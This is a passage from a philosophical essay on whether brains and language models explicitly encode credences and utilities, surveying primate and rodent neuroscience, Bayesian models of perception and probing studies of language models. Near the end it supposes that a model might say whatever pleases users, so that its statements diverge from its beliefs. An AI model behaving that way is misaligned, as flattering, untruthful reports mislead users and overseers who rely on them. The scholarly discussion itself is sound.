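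Savage's theorem finds probabilities that fit an agent's preferences, whether or not those probabilities match the world, whereas Richens and colleagues recover the real probabilities by assuming that the agent succeeds in the real world. To recover the agent's *own* estimates, they would assume instead that it does well by the standards of its own model, which presupposes that it has one. Their theorem doesn't derive utilities either, since we give the agent its goals.

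The method closely resembles the experiment on Robo, where the observers also worked out a probability from the point at which Robo's choice switched. But Robo has a compartment that stays the same while its desires change, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any part of the agent does. Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a world model, but make no claim about how the agent uses it or what the agent knows.

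A policy is a complete set of dispositions to act, so a look-up table can have one. If the robot at the drinks machine only looked up which arm to raise for each value of r, its policy would still carry the information that tea has a probability of about 0.3. But we find this number only by comparing the entries for r = 2 and r = 3, which the robot never does. So the theorem shows that a competent agent's policy carries information about the world, but not that any inner state realises a credence.

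## What has been found inside brains and language models

An agent's choices alone don't show whether any inner variable holds a probability or a utility. To find out, researchers have recorded brain activity in monkeys, rats and mice, and have read and edited the numbers inside language models.

### A test for explicit encoding

Suppose neuroscientists find a signal in the commuter's brain that gets stronger as rain becomes more likely. To show that it encodes her credence in rain, they would need evidence of three things:

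- *Tracking*: the signal changes when her credence changes.
- *Independence*: it still does so when they separate her credence from the things that usually accompany it.
- *Control*: when they alter the signal, her choices change as they would if her credence had changed.

A dark sky usually accompanies a high chance of rain, so a signal that seems to track her credence may only be tracking how dark the sky is. To tell which, the neuroscientists would have to record on mornings when a reliable forecast contradicts the look of the sky. Utilities raise the same problem, because people pay more attention to things they want, get more excited about them and prepare to reach for them.

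Control requires a specific change in her choices. If the neuroscientists raise the signal from its usual level for a credence of 0.3 to its usual level for 0.5, leaving the umbrella should be worth only 5 to her, so she should take it. But she would also take it if they had made her hate getting wet. They could tell which they had changed by offering her a bet on rain for money, because only a higher credence would make that bet more attractive. If her choices just became erratic, that would show that the signal affects them, but not what it encodes.

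The signal doesn't have to lie between 0 and 1. Like the robot Robo, she could have credences even if nothing inside her passed the test.

### Juice choices and the orbitofrontal cortex

The best-known candidates for encoded utilities are neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain just above the eyes. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded 931 of these neurons in two monkeys as they chose between juices. They varied the amounts offered to work out how much of one juice a monkey treated as equal to a given amount of the other.

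Suppose a monkey finds one drop of juice A as good as three drops of juice B. If we use one drop of B as the unit of value, its choices look like this:

| Offer | Value of A offer | Value of B offer | Choice | Value of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | 3 | 2 | A | 3 |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | 3 | 6 | B | 6 |
| 2 drops of A or 3 of B | 6 | 3 | A | 6 |

Some of the neurons followed the value of one of the offers, others the value of the chosen offer, and others which juice the monkey chose. A neuron that follows the chosen value would fire equally in the last two rows, although the monkey gets six drops of B in one and two drops of A in the other, so its firing can't depend on just the taste or the volume. The responses also didn't depend on which side of the screen each juice was on, or on the movement the monkey made to choose.

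This is good evidence of tracking and some evidence of independence. The monkeys always knew what they would get, so the evidence concerns utilities and not credences. It doesn't show control, because Padoa-Schioppa and Assad only recorded the neurons.

Padoa-Schioppa's group later altered the neurons' activity by passing electric currents through the region. Neurons that respond to juice A are mixed in with neurons that respond to juice B, so a current excites both, but the group could still predict which juice the current would favor. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) explains that these neurons adapt to the range of values on offer. The wider the range, the less a neuron's firing rate changes for each unit of value.

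For example, suppose the value of juice A ranges from 0 to 10 in one session and the value of juice B from 0 to 5, and both groups of neurons fire at 0 to 20 spikes per second. An extra spike per second then represents half a unit of value for A but only a quarter of a unit for B. If the current adds four spikes per second to both groups, it should add 2 to the value of A and 1 to the value of B. A monkey that would have chosen a B offer worth 4.5 over an A offer worth 4 should now choose A, because the A offer's value has risen to 6 and the B offer's to only 5.5.

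The monkeys' choices did shift in this way, and the bias towards a juice increased with the difference between the two ranges. Stronger currents made the monkeys' choices more variable instead. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) also found that weak stimulation could disrupt the comparison of values without altering the values of the offers.

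The weak-current experiment comes closer to showing control than any other neural study discussed here, because the researchers predicted the direction of the change, not just that there would be one. The evidence from rodents is less consistent. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), Gardner, Conroy and colleagues switched off the middle part of the region in rats, and the rats chose between goods as before. The same group had already switched off the outer part, also without effect. They confirmed that the method worked by showing it disrupted the rats' behaviour in another task.

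By contrast, *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) found that switching off the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex in mice changed the relative values of juices erratically and made choices more variable. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and a connected region, the dorsomedial striatum, to make economic decisions. These effects show that the orbitofrontal cortex can matter to choice, but they are weaker evidence about what its neurons encode than the monkeys' predictable bias is, because a surgeon could also make the commuter's choices erratic by interfering with her eyesight.

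The rodent results may be compatible if animals need the orbitofrontal cortex only for some choices. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals can make simple choices without it when they have experienced the values directly. They ask whether its main function is to make predictions rather than signal values.

### Choosing without values

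In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that brains don't normally represent values or use them to choose. A value, in their sense, is a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good and doesn't depend on what else is available. They accept that a brain can calculate such numbers when it has to.

Some critics think recordings of neurons don't adequately separate value from other things that correlate with it. Experimenters infer values from choices, so anything that influences an animal's choices will correlate with value, including attention, surprise and the vigour of its movements. The neurons might also just identify the options. In one experiment, monkeys chose between pictures that stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice, and a computer could tell from the activity of the monkeys' neurons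 which amount was on offer. But it could have done this even if the neurons had distinguished four kinds of reward without ranking them.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value, they should respond to two offers of 0.05 millilitres together in much the same way as to one offer of 0.10. This is a good test partly because it doesn't depend on the scale the neurons use. The two smaller offers should produce whatever pattern of firing corresponds to 0.10 millilitres. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this.

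Another objection is that many of these neurons respond to an option differently depending on the alternatives. In a 1999 experiment, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv take these responses to indicate a preference between the two options, not the value of either. However, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, found that the neurons they studied represented a juice's value the same way whichever other juice was offered with it.

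A code that changes with the alternatives could still be a code for utility, because the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary. If the brain used a new zero and unit for each pair of options, it would still pick the better option in every pair. It would go wrong only when comparing options from different pairs. Hayden and Niv describe an experiment in which people made this mistake. The participants first learned which of two options was more likely to win them something, and which of two others was more likely to make them lose something. When later offered the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to choose the losing option.

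If the winning option paid one euro a quarter of the time and the losing option cost one euro a quarter of the time, their expected payoffs were 0.25 and −0.25 euros. Nobody who remembered these values should have chosen the losing option, but someone who had learned only to choose it and avoid the winning one would have.

This suggests that people sometimes learn only a policy (which options to choose), not what the options are worth. Hayden and Niv explain how this could happen with the actor-critic model, a standard method in machine learning that some neuroscientists also apply to the brain. The "critic" estimates how much reward to expect in a situation. When an action turns out better than expected, the "actor" becomes more likely to repeat it, and when it turns out worse, less likely. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with tendencies of 0,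 0, 1 and 0. It then always picks the third action and gets 3 drops, but you couldn't tell from its tendencies that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. The critic does encode a value, but that value is used to adjust the actor's tendencies rather than to choose between actions.

People can also choose by rules of thumb, without calculating a value for each option. The *priority heuristic* compares the worst outcomes first, then their probabilities, and then the best outcomes, and stops at the first large difference. It produces the majority choices in both of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, though no utility function for money could fit both choices. In the first problem, only the gamble might pay nothing, so its worst outcome is worse and the heuristic selects the certain prize. In the second, both options might pay nothing, with nearly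 equal probabilities, so the heuristic selects the option with the larger prize.

The weak-current experiment is harder to explain by attention or by the identity of the juices, but it doesn't rule out that the neurons encode a policy. If they encoded a readiness to choose juice A, exciting them would also lead to more choices of A. The responses of such neurons change with how full an animal is, which is evidence that they encode value, as Hayden and Niv acknowledge. But Hayden and Niv also report that activity in the region changes when experimenters alter preferences by methods that shouldn't affect an item's worth, such as drawing more attention to it.

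Hayden and Niv think it may be impossible in principle to tell neurons that encode value from neurons that encode preference. We would have to find a case where an animal's values and preferences differ, but we measure its values by its preferences. A constructivist would expect this, since on that view there is no fact about what the animal values beyond its preferences. Someone who thinks utility is an independent factor can reply that we should vary the animal's opinions as well. Suppose a monkey learns that one picture now leads to juice only half the time. A neuron that encodes the utility of the juice should respond to the juice as before, while a neuron that encodes preference for the picture should respond less to the picture.

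### Uncertainty in the visual cortex

In *A neural basis of probabilistic computation in visual cortex* (2020), Edgar Walker and colleagues looked for probabilities in the visual cortex of monkeys. The monkeys saw striped patterns and had to decide which of two groups each pattern came from. Both groups had the same average tilt, but the standard deviation was 3 degrees in the narrow group and 15 degrees in the wide group.

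A pattern that looks only slightly tilted probably belongs to the narrow group. How large a tilt should make the monkey choose the wide group depends on how uncertain it is about what it saw. If its perceptual errors have a standard deviation of s degrees and the groups are equally common, the best dividing line is at k degrees from the average, where

k² = ln(b/a) · ab / (b − a), with a = 3² + s² and b = 15² + s².

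The line is at about 5.7 degrees when s is 1 and about 13.4 degrees when s is 10. So if a pattern looks tilted by 8 degrees, a monkey should choose the wide group if it saw the pattern clearly, but the narrow group if it barely saw it, because the apparent tilt could then easily be an error.

Walker and colleagues trained a computer model to take the activity in a monkey's visual cortex on a single trial and estimate how probable that activity would have been for each possible orientation of the pattern the monkey saw. These probabilities form a curve called a *likelihood function*, which is wider when the activity is compatible with more orientations. Predictions based on the whole curve matched the monkeys' decisions better than predictions based only on the most likely orientation, even among trials on which the pattern had the same orientation.

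These results support tracking, and they partly support independence, because the uncertainty varied even when the orientation didn't. But Walker and colleagues didn't test for control, because they didn't alter the activity to see whether the monkeys' decisions would change. Also, their computer model calculated the curve, and the monkeys' brains may use the same activity in another way.

A likelihood function isn't a credence either. To work out how probable an orientation is, a monkey would also have to consider how common it is, which we call its *prior* probability. Charles Findling, Félix Hubert and colleagues looked for priors in mice in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025). Mice had to indicate whether a pattern appeared on the left or the right. For a while it appeared on the left 80% of the time, then 20% of the time, and so on. The mice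 learned to expect it on the more likely side, and the researchers could decode this expectation from at least 20% to 30% of the brain regions they examined, including some involved in the earliest stages of vision.

Information about the mouse's prior seems to be nearly everywhere in its brain, which makes it harder to identify the variable that guides the choice. A mouse that expects the pattern on the left has also usually been choosing left. A model in which each mouse bases its expectation on its own recent choices predicts the mice's behaviour well. That makes it difficult to separate a credence about the next pattern from a tendency to repeat recent choices.

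### Whether Bayesian models describe the brain

Experiments like these are part of a large body of work that models perception as *Bayesian inference*, in which a perceiver combines prior probabilities with new evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether the models' success is a reason to think the brain contains these probabilities.

In *Bayes in the Brain* (2012), Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès recommend an instrumentalist reading of Bayesian models of the brain, as tools for predicting and organising data about behaviour. One of their main examples is how people combine sight and touch. Suppose a block looks 50 millimetres high and feels 56 millimetres high. If vision is twice as reliable as touch, the best estimate gives vision twice the weight, which makes the estimate (2 × 50 + 56) / 3 = 52 millimetres. If we blur the block until vision is only half as reliable, the best estimate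 becomes (50 + 2 × 56) / 3 = 54 millimetres. People's judgments shift in roughly this way. But a brain could produce these estimates without representing how reliable either sense is. Perhaps blurred images just cause weaker signals, which have less influence.

Michael Rescorla, by contrast, argues in *A Realist Perspective on Bayesian Cognitive Science* (2020) that we should treat Bayesian models like other successful scientific theories and accept that what they describe is at least approximately real. The strongest evidence for this comes from experiments in which changing one prior affects several kinds of judgment. For example, people normally assume that light comes from above, so they see a disc that is brighter at the top as a bump. In 2004, Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst let people touch such shapes, with feedback that fitted light from a different direction. This changed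 people's later judgments of shape, and also of how light or dark a surface was, a task they hadn't practised.

We would expect this result if a single assumption about the light contributed to both tasks. An instrumentalist can describe the result by using a new prior in both models, but has no explanation of why the same change works in both. For the same reason, the worrying forecast let us distinguish a commuter who has a credence in rain from one with many separate habits. So I think Rescorla has the better argument about cases like the light. Colombo and Seriès are still right to be cautious when a model fits only one task.

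Rescorla's realism doesn't require explicit encoding, because a brain could realise a prior in many ways. Even if the visual system has credences about the light, the person may not, since the commuter can see bumps and dents without having any opinion about where light usually comes from.

### Utilities in language models

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. Researchers can record and edit the numbers inside it, called activations, far more precisely than they can record or stimulate neurons.

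In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives. They used 500 outcomes, asked about each pair several times and reversed the order of the options. They then looked for utilities that would explain how often a model chose each outcome, assuming that the utilities vary randomly from one occasion to the next. If outcomes x and y have average utilities m(x) and m(y) and variances v(x) and v(y), the probability of choosing x over y is

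Φ( (m(x) − m(y)) / √(v(x) + v(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a variable with a standard normal distribution is below z. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes tested formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would have produced cycles in 25% of the sets. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility.

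This is evidence of as-if fit. To look inside the models, Mazeika and colleagues used *probes*, simple programs trained to predict a quantity from a model's activations. In the larger models, probes predicted an outcome's utility quite well from the activations its description produced.

The probes found a variable that tracks the models' preferences, but they might be detecting how people usually talk about an outcome. Most people would agree that saving a life is good and losing money is bad, and a model trained on human writing has to keep track of which things people describe as good. To show that the variable is independent of this, researchers would have to use outcomes that the model ranks differently from most writers. Mazeika and colleagues also changed models' preferences, but they did so by training the models further rather than by altering the variable, so they did not test whether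 it controls those preferences.

Critics doubt that the preferences are stable enough to call utilities. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), found that the preferences models express can change a great deal with the format of the question. Earlier forced-choice tests had made OpenAI's GPT-4o seem to value the lives of people from some countries more than the lives of people from others. When Khan and colleagues let the model answer that the options were equal, the differences largely disappeared. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities stayed much the same when questions were varied in other ways, such as by translating or rewording them, but they always required a choice. A model that has to choose may consistently do so for a trivial reason, and this will look like a preference.

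### Beliefs and credences in language models

Language models explicitly encode some probabilities. If we ask a model whether it will rain tomorrow, it may assign a probability of 0.3 to the word "yes", and this number determines how often it answers "yes". But 0.3 is the probability that "yes" comes next, not that it will rain. If we ask the model to play a character who always expects rain, the probability of "yes" will rise, even though the model's evidence about the weather hasn't changed.

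A better candidate would be a probability that concerns something in the world and affects what the model writes. An experiment with the board game Othello found a variable of roughly this kind, although not a graded one. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) explains, researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. A probe could then identify from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

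This doesn't show that the model uses a representation of the board. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, the activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from it. So the researchers edited the activations to change the state of a square. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, which it would not have done if it were using only the list of moves. By the test for explicit encoding, this is good evidence that the model encodes the board, though representing a square as black is not the same as having a degree of belief that it is black.

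Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) looked for degrees of belief. They trained small models on sequences produced by a hidden process that moved between a few states. An ideal observer who saw only the sequence would give each state a probability and revise the probabilities with each new symbol. With three states, we can plot the probabilities as a point in a triangle, because they add up to 1. Shai and colleagues found that a linear rule could convert a model's activations into points in this triangle, and that the points formed the intricate pattern predicted for the ideal observer. The activations also distinguished sets of probabilities that gave the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones.

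This is the clearest evidence of encoded probabilities in these systems. The last result bears on whether the probabilities are encoded independently, because predictions of the next symbol are the most obvious thing they might vary with. But Shai and colleagues read the probabilities off the activations without editing the activations, and their models were much smaller than those that people talk to.

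*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements that an inner state of a language model should meet to count as something like a belief.

- *Accuracy*: it should mostly match the truth on subjects where we would expect the model to be well informed.
- *Coherence*: the model's degrees of confidence should fit together. If it gives 0.3 to "It will rain", it should give about 0.7 to "It will not rain".
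- *Uniformity*: the model should represent truth in the same way for different subjects, such as geography and chemistry.
- *Use*: the representation should influence what the model writes.

Use is close to what I have called control. The other three help to establish that the representation concerns truth rather than something correlated with it, but each is too weak alone. For instance, a probe that gave 1 to every sentence without the word "not" and 0 to its negation would satisfy the example of coherence perfectly, but we would learn nothing from it about what the model takes to be true.

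Several groups have reported probes that can distinguish true sentences from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two of the early methods and found that they failed in simple ways. For example, a probe that had learned to recognise true sentences could fail on their negations. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark provided better evidence that models use the information such probes detect. They found a direction in the activations of some models that separated true statements from false ones, and shifting the activations along it could make a model treat a false statement as true.

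Uniformity is still a problem. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Patrick Haller and colleagues tested three kinds of probe on four families of models. They changed how statements were presented without changing their meaning, for example by adding spelling mistakes. The probes became less accurate at telling true statements from false ones as the statements looked less like text the model had probably seen in training. A person who believes that Paris is in France doesn't become less confident when someone misspells "France".

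Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that the evidence did not settle whether language models have beliefs, and in 2026 Goldstein and Levinstein still called the question open. For the most part, different systems have passed different parts of the test. The best evidence of encoded probabilities comes from small models, while larger ones provide some evidence that a representation of truth affects what they write. I know of no experiment that has raised a large model's credence in a proposition by a measured amount and found that its decisions changed as expected utility theory predicts.

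### The interpretationist case

An interpretationist doesn't have to wait for such an experiment. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) emphasise in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism requires neither consciousness nor any particular inner correlate of a belief or intention.

"Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?" contrasts the idea that language models have attitudes with the view that a model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written without having attitudes of its own. The second view can explain how a model's new sentences have meaning. A photocopy of the word "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because someone once wrote the original, and new sentences can inherit their meaning from the training text in a similar but more complicated way. But if a model invents an object and gives it a new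 name, the name can't inherit its reference from the training text. If the model has beliefs and intentions, we can explain the name as we would explain a person's, by saying that the model intended it to refer to the new object.

Goldstein and Levinstein find the best behavioural evidence in programs that use language models to carry out long tasks. A coding agent can divide a large job into parts, write the software, test it and change its plan when something fails. It is natural to say the agent believes a certain file contains an error, wants to satisfy the user and intends to fix the file next.

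They also explain why this may be premature. Most seriously, a small change in the wording of a request can make a model behave very differently, which we would not expect of something that pursues a goal by whatever means are available. Users set the agents' goals, and an agent that begins each session without memories has no lasting set of beliefs. An agent's behaviour also reflects its original training, its later training, and instructions from the developer and the user, which may not combine into one coherent set of desires.

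Some of these doubts are stronger than others. An employee can want to finish a job because someone asked her to, so I don't think goals have to be self-generated. A developer can also let an agent keep notes between sessions. Some philosophers think that a belief must be able to change in response to evidence, and a model's weights don't change while we use it. But Goldstein and Levinstein reply that its activations do change as it reads new information, so the model could revise its beliefs within a conversation.

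They suggest two answers to the problem of instability. Perhaps each conversation involves a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and what a model says often differs from what it believes. But if we may introduce a new agent whenever the behaviour changes, we need a separate description for each, and by Dennett's standard we lose much of the advantage of ascribing beliefs. If a model instead says whatever pleases us, its statements are poor evidence of its beliefs, and we have to rely on its other actions or on its activations.

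Goldstein and Levinstein regard the behavioural evidence as suggestive but inconclusive. They expect the question to be easier for those who think beliefs are inner representations, because researchers can examine everything inside a language model but have much more limited behavioural evidence about it than about people.

### What a positive or negative result would mean

Suppose neuroscientists found a signal in the commuter's brain that passed every part of the test for her credence in rain. Dennett could welcome this as a discovery about what produces the pattern in her behaviour, although he didn't think her beliefs depended on there being such a signal. The signal would matter to him mainly when two interpretations predicted her behaviour equally well, as Jones's and Brown's did. Lewis would treat the signal as a good candidate for what realises her credence, provided it had similar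 effects in most other people.

A constructivist could accept the discovery and still say that her credence is only a pattern in her preferences. But it would be harder to say why we shouldn't call the signal her credence. If raising this one signal changed her choices about umbrellas, picnics and bets just as a higher credence in rain should, the signal would explain the pattern that the constructivist calls her credence.

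If the neuroscientists found no such signal, the constructivist wouldn't have to change anything. Neither would Dennett, provided her behaviour still showed the pattern, nor Lewis, since he lets one large state realise all her credences. Lewis would be troubled if the neuroscientists found that she had only a policy, like the actor with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0, and that no state of her brain made the contribution of an opinion or a desire. New evidence about the weather or a new dislike of getting wet would then change what she did only after she had practised. She would have neither credences nor utilities in Lewis's sense, unless people in general had states that played those roles and she shared them. She would lack them on Dennett's view too, but only because predictions of her next move from what she had just heard on the radio would usually be wrong.

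The same distinction applies to language models. A cleanly encoded probability wouldn't satisfy Dennett if the model's behaviour changed with every rewording of the prompt, and it wouldn't satisfy Lewis if it had no stable effect on what the model did. A coding agent that pursued its goals reliably for months could satisfy Dennett even if every probe failed. Lewis would want to know whether the probes failed because the agent's opinions were spread through one large state, or because nothing inside the agent changed with the evidence and combined with its goals to produce its behaviour.
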